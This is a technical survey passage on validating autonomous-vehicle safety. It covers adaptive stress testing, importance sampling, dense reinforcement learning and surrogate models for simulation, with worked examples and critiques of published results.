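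Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The algorithm lost 10,000 points if a run ended without a collision, plus 1,000 points for each metre left between car and pedestrian. It also lost a few points at every step, with larger losses for less probable disturbances. It therefore learned to cause a collision with behaviour as ordinary as possible.

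### Many failures, few faults

Warner and colleagues tried adaptive stress testing on the truck that had survived 2,000 random cut-ins. The algorithm could add errors to the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle was. After training, 94.6% of 300 runs ended in a collision.

As with any targeted search, this percentage is not a failure rate. The random runs are better evidence of the rate. They produced no collisions, which by the 3/n rule puts the collision rate below 0.15% per cut-in with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to this type of cut-in and to the sensor errors the researchers assumed, which they intended as an upper limit and did not measure. The bound is also weak, because a vehicle that met such a cut-in every 20 miles and collided in 0.15% of them would crash about every 13,000 miles.

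The hundreds of collisions point to far fewer faults. Warner and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing tends to settle on one pattern of failure, and their analysis sorted the errors behind 300 collisions into three groups. They also tried a diffusion model, retraining it repeatedly on the most dangerous runs so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and needed sensor errors that were much less improbable, so they may be more useful to engineers deciding what to repair first.

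The researchers judged four of the nine collisions unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. On average, though, the required braking passed this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so an earlier reaction might have prevented some of them.

Other searches have returned mostly unavoidable collisions. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, searched for 25 failures at a pedestrian crossing. In all 25, the car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to the car. When the researchers rewarded the algorithm for finding failures that differed from earlier ones, 15 of the 25 were still like this. In four of the others, the car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six, a second car followed the first too closely. Koren and colleagues blamed the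 pedestrian in two of their three scenarios. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they had stepped off the kerb.

NSGA-II can have a similar problem, because it searches for the most dangerous combinations of scores rather than for every region where the system fails. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, stress that the failures found should be spread across all of these regions, not clustered in one part. A later section discusses how to measure this spread, or coverage.

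Published scores often count similar failures separately, a practice that *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises. The paper also objects that the leaderboard of CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, adds up failures from several kinds of test without explaining how often each kind of situation occurs on real roads.

### How many random runs a rare failure needs

To estimate a failure rate without a search, a tester can draw scenarios at random with the frequencies they have in real traffic and count the failures. Suppose the true probability of failure is P and the tester makes n independent runs. The share of failures has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n). Dividing by P gives the relative standard error, which for small P is about

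1/√(nP).

For the relative error to be 10%, nP has to be 100, so the tester needs enough runs to see about 100 failures. If the system fails in one cut-in out of 100,000, that takes ten million runs. At 47 seconds each, they would take one machine about 15 years.

*Subset simulation* can reduce the number of runs needed by splitting the rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, the gap might shrink below five metres in 1 of 100 cut-ins, then below two metres in 1 of 50 of those, and the vehicles might collide in 1 of 20 of those. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a collision probability of 1 in 100,000, and a tester can estimate each of the three with a few thousand runs. The method requires a way to continue from the runs that reached each stage.

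### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* takes a different route. The tester deliberately runs dangerous scenarios too often and then corrects for this in the calculation. As before, let p(x) be the natural share of scenario x, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if not. The tester draws scenarios with other probabilities q(x) and multiplies each result by a weight,

w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

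A scenario that the tester runs 1,000 times too often thus counts for only a thousandth. The estimate is the average of w(x)f(x) over all runs. Its expected value is

Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = P,

because q cancels out. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test campaign, though any one campaign may come out too high or too low. The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero for every scenario that can occur and in which the system fails.

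For a numerical example, suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 combines a very short gap with a wet road, and that the system fails in 10% of these cut-ins and in no others. The true failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. The tester makes 2,000 runs and devotes half of them to the dangerous type:

| | Short gap, wet road | All other cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Natural share | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
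| Weight | 0.0002 | about 2 |
| Number of runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected collisions | 100 | 0 |

The unweighted collision rate is 100 in 2,000, or 5%, which is 5,000 times too high. With weights, the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Its relative standard error is about 10%. Random sampling would need ten million runs to reach the same precision.

### How importance sampling misses failures

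Suppose the system also fails whenever a low sun hides the other car, which happens in 2 of every 100,000 cut-ins. The true failure rate is then 3 in 100,000. If the tester never simulates a low sun, the estimate remains 1 in 100,000 and the calculated standard error remains 10%, so the tester can't detect the mistake from the results.

Including a few such scenarios may still leave the estimate wrong. Suppose the tester's "other cut-ins" contain low sun at half its natural share. A campaign of 2,000 runs then has a 2% chance of including even one low-sun scenario. About 98 campaigns in 100 will still give an estimate of roughly 1 in 100,000. The other two will record a collision with a weight of 2, which raises their estimate to about 1 in 1,000. These estimates are correct on average, but nearly every campaign is wrong by a factor of three or more.

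Yang and colleagues always draw a fixed fraction of their scenarios from the natural distribution, so that no region has zero probability of being sampled. They point out that this will eventually cover all failures, but that guarantee assumes unlimited testing. The campaign just described draws about half of its runs this way and still usually misses the low sun.

Another difficulty is that a few runs with huge weights can dominate the estimate when scenarios are long. If simulated drivers make a decision every tenth of a second, the weight of a 40-second run is a product of 400 ratios for each driver, one per decision. Even if every ratio is only 1.05, the product for one driver is about 300 million. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by changing the natural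 behaviour only at a few selected moments, so that the ratio is exactly 1 at all others.

### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method used hand-written rules to choose those moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because crashes are so rare that almost all of the training data carry no information about them. The researchers kept only the steps at which some manoeuvre by the surrounding cars would change the chance of a crash, and joined these steps together. In practice, they identified these steps using a rough estimate of the crash risk over the next second or so. In one experiment, where the goal was to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 80.5% of the training runs entirely and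 99.3% of all steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, whereas a network trained on all the data made no progress.

In the safety tests, the surrounding cars followed models built from recorded driving in Michigan. At critical moments, the network set the probability that one selected car would make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, while the others drove naturally. The researchers weighted each crash as described above and counted the tests needed for the 90% confidence interval to narrow to within 30% of the estimated crash rate.

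| Test | Natural traffic | Dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million tests | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

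The paper summarises this as a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The lower end is well supported. On the 400-metre motorway, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and found a crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million. The accelerated tests crashed about 20,000 times as often, and their weighted crash rate agreed with the natural one. But there were only about 37 natural crashes, too few to reveal an error of 10%. The network also worked for a second driving model without further training, again with a speed-up of about 1,000.

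The largest speed-ups come from the test tracks, where a real Lincoln MKZ drove among simulated cars. The figures for natural driving there were calculated, because measuring them would have taken 25 million laps. The researchers also used simplified traffic models on the tracks, and the car received the simulated vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not examine whether its own sensors would have detected them. All the speed-ups exclude the training, which ran on 500 processor cores.

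One of the paper's experiments shows how easily such a network can miss failures. When the researchers trained it on data from its own choices, it caused more and more crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low because the network had stopped choosing some manoeuvres that would have led to other crashes. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule, under which the selected car made a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

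Later work builds the method into complete test programmes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose an assessment that an outside body could carry out without access to the manufacturer's software. It combines predefined scenarios, similar to a human driving test, with an estimate of the crash rate by importance sampling. A test designed around one driving system may suit another badly, so Yang and colleagues adjust the choice of scenarios as results from the new system arrive. Both papers extend the 2023 study's method and share authors with it, so they are not independent replications.

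In the 2023 paper, "unbiased" means that the accelerated tests give the same average result as the simulated natural traffic. Feng and colleagues argue that this result also represents safety on real roads, because the traffic models come from recorded driving. This claim is harder to defend because models fitted to ordinary driving can badly underestimate rare, dangerous behaviour. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that importance sampling and related methods typically require detailed data or validated simulation models. Errors in how often the traffic model produces each behaviour carry over into the estimated crash rate, and more runs will not correct them.

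## How does a surrogate model stand in for a simulation run?

Most of the searches described so far run the simulator for every scenario they consider. At 47 seconds per run, that limits one machine to about 1,800 scenarios a day. A surrogate model is a learned model that needs little computation and predicts the result of a simulation run without running it. Surrogate models are unrelated to surrogate safety measures such as TTC, which are computed from near misses and used in place of crash counts.

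Researchers use the word "surrogate" for three different things:

| Kind | What it replaces | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predictor | A whole simulation run | The scenario's parameters | A danger score or a probability of failure |
| Stand-in driver | The ADS, while testers choose scenarios | The traffic around the ego vehicle | Steering, braking and acceleration |
| World model | The simulator and the system under test, step by step | The starting conditions | A predicted course of events and its result |

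A stand-in driver still needs a simulator, so it is not strictly a surrogate model. But testers often train an outcome predictor on its results and then use that predictor to test a different system.

### Predicting a result from the scenario's parameters

An outcome predictor learns from completed simulation runs. Each training example pairs the parameters of one scenario with the result of its run. For a cut-in, the inputs might be the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. Anything else that varies from run to run, such as another driver's random choices, appears as noise in the training data.

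A surrogate model can be a *classifier*, which predicts whether the run will fail or how probable a failure is. It can also be a *regressor*, which predicts a score, such as the smallest distance between the cars. Regressors usually suit a search better because the search's fitness function is also a score.

*Gaussian process regression*, also known as Kriging, is a common choice because it gives both a prediction and an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar results. The similarity of two scenarios x and x′ is typically

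r(x, x′) = exp(−d²/(2L²)),

where d is the distance between their parameters and L sets how quickly the similarity fades. For an untried scenario x, the predicted score m and its variance s² are

m(x) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ and s²(x) = A × [1 − Σ wᵢ r(xᵢ, x)].

The sums run over all completed runs, yᵢ is the score of run i, and A is the variance before any runs. The weights wᵢ solve one equation for each completed run i:

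Σⱼ r(xᵢ, xⱼ) wⱼ = r(xᵢ, x).

If the simulator has already run x itself, that run gets a weight of 1 and the variance is zero. Far from every completed run, the weights shrink towards zero and the variance returns to A. (In practice, software first subtracts the average score, chooses A and L to fit the data, and adds a term for noise.)

### When to skip a run

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and a car cuts in at 20 m/s. The system under test starts to brake after half a second, at 4 m/s², so it needs a gap of 17.5 metres to avoid a collision. The tester doesn't know this and sees only the results of runs. The score is the smallest distance between the cars in metres or, if they collide, the negative of the impact speed in metres per second, so a score below zero is a failure.

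The simulator has completed two runs. A gap of 10 metres gave a score of −7.7, and a gap of 30 metres gave 12.5. With L = 10 metres and A = 100, the formulas give these predictions for three other gaps, where the interval is m ± 1.96s:

| Gap | Predicted score | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | −6.6 | −10.3 to −3.0 | Record a failure, skip the run |
| 18 m | −0.2 | −11.3 to 10.8 | Run the simulator |
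| 28 m | 11.6 | 8.0 to 15.3 | Record a pass, skip the run |

The tester skips a run if the whole interval lies on one side of the failure threshold, and calls the simulator otherwise. For a gap of 18 metres, the simulator returns a score of 0.5, a pass by half a metre. This result also narrows the intervals for neighbouring scenarios. For a gap of 20 metres, the interval was −9.1 to 14.2 before the run and is 1.8 to 4.8 after it, so the tester can skip that scenario too.

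If several candidates need a real run, the choice between them depends on the aim. A tester looking for the boundary between passes and failures can pick the candidate whose verdict is most uncertain. A tester looking for the worst failure can pick the candidate whose interval has the smallest lower bound, m(x) − 1.96s(x). Both rules lead to the 18-metre gap in the table.

The verdicts for skipped runs rest on the assumption that results change smoothly with the gap. If the software lost track of the other car only at gaps between 27 and 29 metres, the interval for 28 metres would not show the failure.

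Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, use a simpler interval that works with any regressor. They train the regressor on 80% of the completed runs, measure its average error on the other 20%, and use that error as the margin for every prediction. With an average error of 2, a predicted score of 8 gives an interval of 6 to 10, so the method records a pass. A predicted score of −1 gives −3 to 1, so the simulator has to run. This interval is much narrower than a 95% interval. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 42% are larger than the average error, so some skipped runs close to the threshold will get the wrong verdict.

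### Surrogates inside a search

A more cautious approach uses predictions to rule scenarios out but never accepts a prediction as a final result. *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2016) did this for a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. Each scenario had five parameters: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and position (two coordinates). One simulation run took about two minutes.

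The researchers ran 1,000 scenarios and trained a neural network to predict each of three scores: the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the most urgent warning area, and the smallest time to collision. On runs held back from training, the networks accounted for 99%, 84% and 89% of the variation in these scores, respectively. The scores were easier to predict because the car and the pedestrian both moved at constant speed and the system only issued warnings, so the scores depended on geometry and not on whether the software detected the pedestrian.

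The networks then assisted NSGA-II, the genetic search explained in the previous section, with a population of ten. For each new scenario, the method computes an optimistic score (as dangerous as the 95% interval allows) and a pessimistic one (as harmless as it allows). If a scenario that the simulator has already run ranks first against the optimistic scores of all the untried ones, it goes into the next generation. Otherwise, the simulator runs the untried scenario with the best pessimistic score, and the method ranks everything again. This continues until the next generation is full. Every scenario in it has been simulated, so at worst a bad prediction makes the method discard a scenario it should have kept. The paper puts the chance of such a mistake at 2.5% per generation, but 2.5% is the chance for a single prediction, and each generation requires 30 predictions.

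With the networks, the search needed an average of 7.9 simulator runs per generation instead of ten. Over 40 searches of 150 minutes each, it found somewhat better scenarios on average than NSGA-II alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The worst of the 40 searches was clearly better with the networks than without, which matters to a tester who has time for only one. The 1,000 simulator runs that produced the training data took about 33 hours, and the networks saved about 40 minutes per search, so it would take about 50 searches to recover that time.

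In *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) rely much more heavily on predictions. They tested Pylot, an open-source automated driving system, in the CARLA simulator, where one run took 5 to 10 minutes. Their method, SAMOTA, searches for violations of six requirements: staying in the centre of the lane, avoiding vehicles, avoiding pedestrians, avoiding fixed objects, obeying traffic rules, and arriving on time. It alternates between two searches.

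The *global search* covers the whole range of scenarios. For each requirement that the system has not yet violated, SAMOTA trains three regressors on all the runs so far: a Gaussian process, a polynomial and a radial basis function network, which adds up bell-shaped curves. A genetic search then evaluates scenarios using only the regressors' combined predictions. When the search ends, the simulator runs at most two scenarios per requirement, the one with the worst predicted violation and the one on which the regressors disagree most. Running the second improves the next round of predictions even if the system passes.

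The *local search* explores the dangerous regions in more detail. SAMOTA takes the 20% of completed runs that came closest to a violation, groups similar ones into clusters and trains a separate surrogate on each cluster. It uses each surrogate to find the scenario with the worst predicted outcome, then runs that scenario in the simulator. A single surrogate trained on all these runs did significantly worse because the runs were too scattered for one simple curve to fit.

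Within two hours, SAMOTA made Pylot violate significantly more requirements than random search or two genetic searches without surrogates did. Across all pairings of a SAMOTA search with a random search, SAMOTA did better in about 81%, counting ties as half. The genetic searches without surrogates did not significantly beat random search because they completed only about five generations. SAMOTA completed more than 800, but nearly all of them used surrogate predictions instead of simulation runs.

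The surrogates need time to become useful. When SAMOTA started without data, one of the ordinary genetic searches was ahead after 20 minutes, but SAMOTA later overtook it. Starting with 587 completed runs removed this delay, but the advantage disappeared after 80 minutes. At 5 to 10 minutes each, those runs would take two to four days, so they are worth using only if the developer already has them from earlier tests.

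### From predicted results to rules about failures

Surrogates can also help explain failures. Earlier searches returned many collisions that no driver could have avoided. Jodat and colleagues call a failure *spurious* if it occurs because the test violates the conditions under which the system is meant to work. They looked for rules that describe such failures, mainly in an aircraft autopilot and a network router rather than a car.

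The method generates random tests and applies the interval rule to each. It trains up to seven kinds of regressor on the completed runs and uses the one with the lowest current error, because no single kind was always the most accurate. The simulated and predicted results form a large set of labelled tests. A rule-learning program then searches this set for simple conditions under which the system fails.

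One requirement was that the autopilot reach the desired altitude within 500 seconds. The program found that the autopilot failed whenever the aircraft's nose pointed steeply down and the engine had almost no throttle for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, it cannot climb like this, so these failures were not evidence of a fault in the autopilot. For a cut-in, the program might find that every run with a TTC below some value ends in a collision. Engineers could then compare that value with the limit in UN Regulation No. 157.

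The rules correctly predicted the outcome of 83% of tests on average. They predicted 88% of the failures, but 28% of the tests they predicted to fail passed. A tester who excluded every scenario covered by such a rule could therefore exclude some that the system should handle. People still have to check each rule, because a real fault can produce an equally simple one.

### Why a stand-in driver misjudges what is hard

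Choosing good scenarios can take many thousands of trial runs. If the ADS is too slow to run that often, or an outside tester can't get access to it, the tester may run a simpler driver model instead. The tester then trains an outcome predictor on its results and uses the predictor to select scenarios for the ADS.

Yang and colleagues define the error in this procedure as

g(x) = f*(x) − f(x),

where f*(x) is the probability that the real system fails in scenario x and f(x) is the predictor's estimate. Suppose the stand-in reacts slowly but always detects other cars, while the real ADS reacts quickly but can miss a car against a low sun. These are possible values for two cut-ins:

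| Cut-in | f (from the stand-in) | f* (real system) | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 12 m, good light | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Gap of 30 m, low sun | 0.01 | 0.30 | +0.29 |

The predictor selects many cut-ins like the first and hardly any like the second, so the tester uses most of the runs on situations that the real ADS usually handles.

Yang and colleagues correct the predictor with results from the system under test. When many runs are possible, they retrain the predictor's neural network after every 5,000 tests. They keep each round of training short because longer training could erase what the network learned from the stand-in.

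For smaller budgets, they start with several predictors, each trained on a different stand-in, and combine them as

f(x) = α₁f₁(x) + α₂f₂(x) + α₃f₃(x),

where the shares α are not negative and add up to 1. The test results then mainly serve to adjust three shares, whereas retraining a whole network means adjusting many thousands of values. Importance weights compensate for the fact that the tests include too many dangerous scenarios.

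The experiments used three tasks, none of which involved driving: a chase between simulated predators and prey, a group of agents moving to landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged robot walking over obstacles. The researchers measured the predictor's *average precision*, which is 1 if it ranks every failure above every pass, and about equal to the failure rate if it ranks them at random. After 150,000 tests with retraining, average precision rose from 0.12 to 0.59 for the landmarks task, but only from 0.08 to 0.16 for the chase and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the robot.

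With only 10,000 tests, combining three predictors worked better than retraining one, with scores of 0.54, 0.15 and 0.22 compared with 0.21, 0.10 and 0.21. But one of the three had been trained on data from the agent under test, and the method mostly had to identify that predictor. A tester with a new ADS would have no such predictor. These test counts are also large for driving simulators. At 47 seconds per run, one machine would need more than five days for 10,000 tests and 82 days for 150,000.

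In the chase, the predictor detected far fewer failures when it selected all of its own training data. The share it detected fell from 56% to 10% when the researchers tested only scenarios with a high predicted risk. Its alarms became more reliable, but it was no longer trained on failures in other scenarios. When half of the tests came from the natural distribution, it detected 42% of failures.

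### Predicting the run step by step

Outcome predictors work best when a few numbers describe the whole scenario. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) generates tests in which the surroundings can change at every step, so one test is a sequence of up to 2,500 actions. The paper rejects SAMOTA for this task because it is unrealistic to build an accurate surrogate for such long inputs.

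A world model predicts one step at a time instead. The generative world models described earlier produce camera and lidar signals for the real driving software. A world model used as a surrogate also imitates that software, so neither the simulator nor the software has to run during the search.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, built such a surrogate for agents trained by reinforcement learning on three tasks: parking a simulated car among other parked cars, keeping a humanoid robot upright, and keeping a small simulated car called DonkeyCar on a track using camera images. None of the agents was a complete ADS in moving traffic.

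The training data come from the log of the agent's own training, which records what the agent observed and did at every step and whether each attempt failed. Earlier surrogates for such agents used only the starting conditions and the final result. DreamTest's neural network starts from a description of the scenario, such as the shape of the track. At each step, it predicts the agent's next action, the resulting situation, the probability that the run ends there, and a failure score. It does this several times for each scenario, with some randomness, and computes

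score = average over the predicted runs of Σₜ eₜ fₜ,

where eₜ is the probability that the run ends at step t and fₜ is the failure score at that step. A high failure score therefore counts for little at a moment when the run is unlikely to end.

DreamTest uses the score only to rank scenarios. Each method in the comparison proposed 50 scenarios, and the simulator then ran all of them. The table gives the average number of these that failed and were not already in the training log. The surrogate methods used groups of ten models and the search algorithm that suited them best.

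| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Best method without a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

The advantage over the best other surrogate was statistically significant for parking and DonkeyCar, but not for the humanoid. A further experiment suggests that this is because the humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it falls, whereas a car's result depends more on what happens during the run. Xu and colleagues kept the trained network but made it predict failures directly from the scenario, without working through the steps. Its average precision fell from 0.39 to 0.18 for DonkeyCar and from 0.16 to 0.12 for parking, but hardly changed for the humanoid.

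Training one model took between 20 minutes and an hour. A group of ten models could then rank 3,000 scenarios in about 30 seconds, while a simulator that needed 30 seconds per run would take 25 hours to run them all. The predicted runs were only roughly right. In some DonkeyCar runs, the predicted car kept going past the point where the real one had left the track. Such errors made the failure scores too low, but the ranking could still be useful.

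Good predictions did not always help the search. When a genetic algorithm started from known DonkeyCar failures, an average of 33 of the 37 failures it found were exact copies of old ones. Ranking new random tracks avoided these copies and produced the 12.2 new failures in the table.

The method also needs the agent's training log. An ADS with a hand-written planner has no such log, so its developer would first have to record many simulator runs. A learned agent does have a log, but it covers earlier versions of the agent as well as the final one. When Xu and colleagues repeated logged scenarios with the final agents, the result changed in 2% of cases for parking, 8% for the humanoid and 10% for DonkeyCar.

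## How far can a surrogate's predictions be trusted?

A tester can use a surrogate to choose which scenarios to simulate, or can record its predictions in place of simulation results. A wrong prediction does limited damage if it only affects the choice of scenarios, because every recorded result still comes from a simulation. If the prediction replaces the simulation, an error can hide a failure permanently. Skipping simulations therefore requires accurate predictions in the rare scenarios that make the system fail, which is where surrogates are weakest.

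### Rare failures leave little to learn from

*Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues, 2021) compared four kinds of surrogate on four simulated driving tasks: emergency braking (5 parameters), following another car (13), lane keeping (15) and parking (20). Only about ten of 10,000 parking scenarios spread evenly over the parameter ranges were critical, meaning that the car hit something at more than 10 km/h, and all four surrogates predicted such crashes poorly.

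Training minimises the average error over all runs, so ten crashes in 10,000 runs have little influence on the surrogate. A classifier that always predicted a pass would be right 99.9% of the time and find no crashes.

The parking log that Xu and colleagues used for DreamTest contained more failures, 132 in 5,099 attempts, but still too few for accurate prediction. When the researchers checked predictions against the final agent, DreamTest had an average precision of 0.120, compared with 0.061 for the best of five conventional surrogates and 0.014 expected from random ranking.

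Testers can add failures to the training set deliberately. Jodat and colleagues use SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), which places new scenarios on the line between two similar failures. Failures at gaps of 8 and 12 metres might produce a new scenario at 10 metres. The simulator then runs the new scenario, because it may pass. This gives the surrogate more examples near known failures, but it doesn't help with a kind of failure that the original sample missed.

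Adding failures to the training data also distorts predicted probabilities. Suppose 1% of scenarios fail and the tester trains a classifier on equal numbers of passes and failures. Where the classifier predicts a 50% chance of failure, the true chance is about 1%. Xu and colleagues overrepresent failures in training, so they use DreamTest's scores only to rank scenarios.

### Training cases matter more than the type of model

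The four surrogates that Winkelmann and colleagues compared were:

- Gaussian processes, which the previous section explained.
- Deep Gaussian processes, in which the outputs of one layer of Gaussian processes feed the next.
- Extra-trees, which average the predictions of many partly random decision trees.
- Bayesian neural networks, which predict both a score and its uncertainty. The version in this study repeated each prediction with different neurons switched off, to see how much the result varied.

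The researchers trained each model in ten rounds, adding 500 scenarios per round for emergency braking and 1,000 for the other tasks. They repeated every experiment 50 times. In one version, the training scenarios were spread evenly. In the other, each round favoured scenarios whose verdict was uncertain, using the weight

a = 1 − 2 × |P − 0.5|,

where P is the predicted probability that the scenario is critical. The weight is 1 if P is 0.5, and 0 if the model is certain either way. A scenario with P = 0.4 has a weight of 0.8, so it is eight times as likely to be chosen as one with P = 0.05.

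With this targeted selection, the worst of the four models often predicted critical cases better than the best model trained on evenly spread scenarios, so the choice of training scenarios mattered more than the choice of model.

The type of model still made a difference. The Bayesian neural network gave the best predictions in three of the four tasks, but a small fraction of its predictions were badly wrong. In lane keeping, it treated the controller's rare instabilities as noise. Gaussian processes were less accurate in most scenarios but more dependable across nearly all of them. Winkelmann and colleagues suggest using flexible models such as the neural network for early exploration, and Gaussian processes for evidence that supports a release.

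Targeted selection worked much better for finding most critical cases than for finding all of them. With any model except the extra-trees, a tester could find 90% of them by running a selected group of scenarios where critical cases were at least 100 times as common as in the whole range. Suppose one million parking scenarios include 1,000 critical ones. A hundredfold increase would let the tester find 900 of them in 9,000 runs. But the advantage sometimes disappeared entirely for the last 10%, so finding all 1,000 could take close to a million runs, and a surrogate like this can't show that no failures are left.

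### Why errors gather at the pass/fail boundary

A prediction error changes a scenario's pass or fail result only if it moves the predicted score across the failure threshold. Suppose a score below zero is a failure, and the surrogate's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The surrogate would then misclassify a scenario with a true score of 3 about once in 740 predictions, and one with a true score of 0.5 about three times in ten.

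The errors can also be larger near the boundary. A standard Gaussian process assumes that results change equally smoothly everywhere. But in a cut-in, the smallest time to collision may change little between time gaps of 8 and 10 seconds and a lot between 1 and 3 seconds. Winkelmann and colleagues add that results may vary more where the ADS switches from one decision to another. If a little sensor noise determines whether the software brakes, the same scenario can pass in one run and fail in the next.

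A search makes the problem worse because it moves toward this region. It also selects the scenarios with the most dangerous predicted scores, including those that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be dangerous. The average error on randomly chosen scenarios therefore understates the error during a search. The interval rule described in the previous section has this weakness because it uses that average as its safety margin.

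### Predicting whether two simulators agree

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast simulator and a detailed one, and predicts only whether both would give the same verdict, not what the ADS will do. The fast simulator has simplified vehicle physics and gives the driving software the exact positions of other road users. The detailed simulator models the physics more fully and, in two of the three scenarios, also models the lidar signals.

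The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and recorded whether the verdicts matched. They then trained a classifier to predict the probability of a match from the scenario's parameters. During an NSGA-II search, a scenario goes to the fast simulator if this probability is above 0.8, and otherwise to the detailed one.

The experiments used two driving stacks that also run on real research vehicles. Autoware Mini, a compact version of the open-source Autoware software, had to handle a crossing pedestrian and a vehicle cutting in front, with CARLA as the detailed simulator. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes on a motorway among other cars, with BeamNG.tech as the detailed simulator and CommonRoad as the fast one. Each method searched each scenario six times, for 2.5 to 6 hours per search. The experiments took more than 27,000 simulations.

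The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most of these matching verdicts were passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. When the verdicts differed, most of the scenarios failed only in the detailed simulator.

The table shows the average number of failures that the detailed simulator confirmed per search. The percentages show the share of clusters (groups of similar failures) that each method reached over its six searches.

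| Method | Pedestrian | Cut-in | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 (23%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (22%) |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 (60%) | 129 (83%) | 16 (77%) |
| Surrogate and detailed simulator | 164 (11%) | 88 (17%) | 37 (55%) |
| SimFusion | 247 (94%) | 177 (100%) | 44 (88%) |

SimFusion found an average of 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone across the three scenarios, and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. In the cut-in scenario, the surrogate method considered 825 scenarios per search, compared with 320 for the detailed simulator alone, but found a third fewer failures, probably because wrong predictions steered the search towards the wrong scenarios. In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate method found twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone but reached far fewer clusters, which means many of its failures were similar.

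The clusters came from the failures of all four methods together. A figure of 100% therefore covers only the clusters that these methods found, and other kinds of failure may exist. SimFusion also supplied about half of the failures, so it strongly influenced how the clusters formed.

SimFusion missed failures too. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that the search had recorded as passes in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario 20% of the sample failed, and in the lane change 16% did.

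### How strong is the case against surrogates?

SimFusion's developers also built the surrogate method that it beat. They followed Jodat and colleagues' interval rule and trained the surrogate on the detailed runs of the same 592 scenarios, or about 200 for each driving task. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues had used 1,000 runs for a single task. Jodat and colleagues also retrain their surrogate as new results arrive, but the SimFusion paper does not mention doing this. The surrogate might have done better with more training runs or with retraining.

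SimFusion's advantage is also less certain for the lane change. Sorokin and colleagues report that all differences between SimFusion and the other methods are statistically significant. Yet three of the six surrogate searches found 47, 50 and 56 failures, while the six SimFusion searches found between 37 and 48. A rank-sum test on the published counts shows no significant difference between the two methods.

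To test how much the prediction of agreement contributes, the researchers also tried choosing between the two simulators at random. SimFusion did only 17% better than random choice for Autoware Mini and 22% better for FrenetiX. If these percentages apply to the averages in the table, random choice alone would achieve about 70% of SimFusion's gain over the detailed simulator. Most of the benefit may therefore come from mixing fast and detailed runs, and less of it from predicting when they agree.

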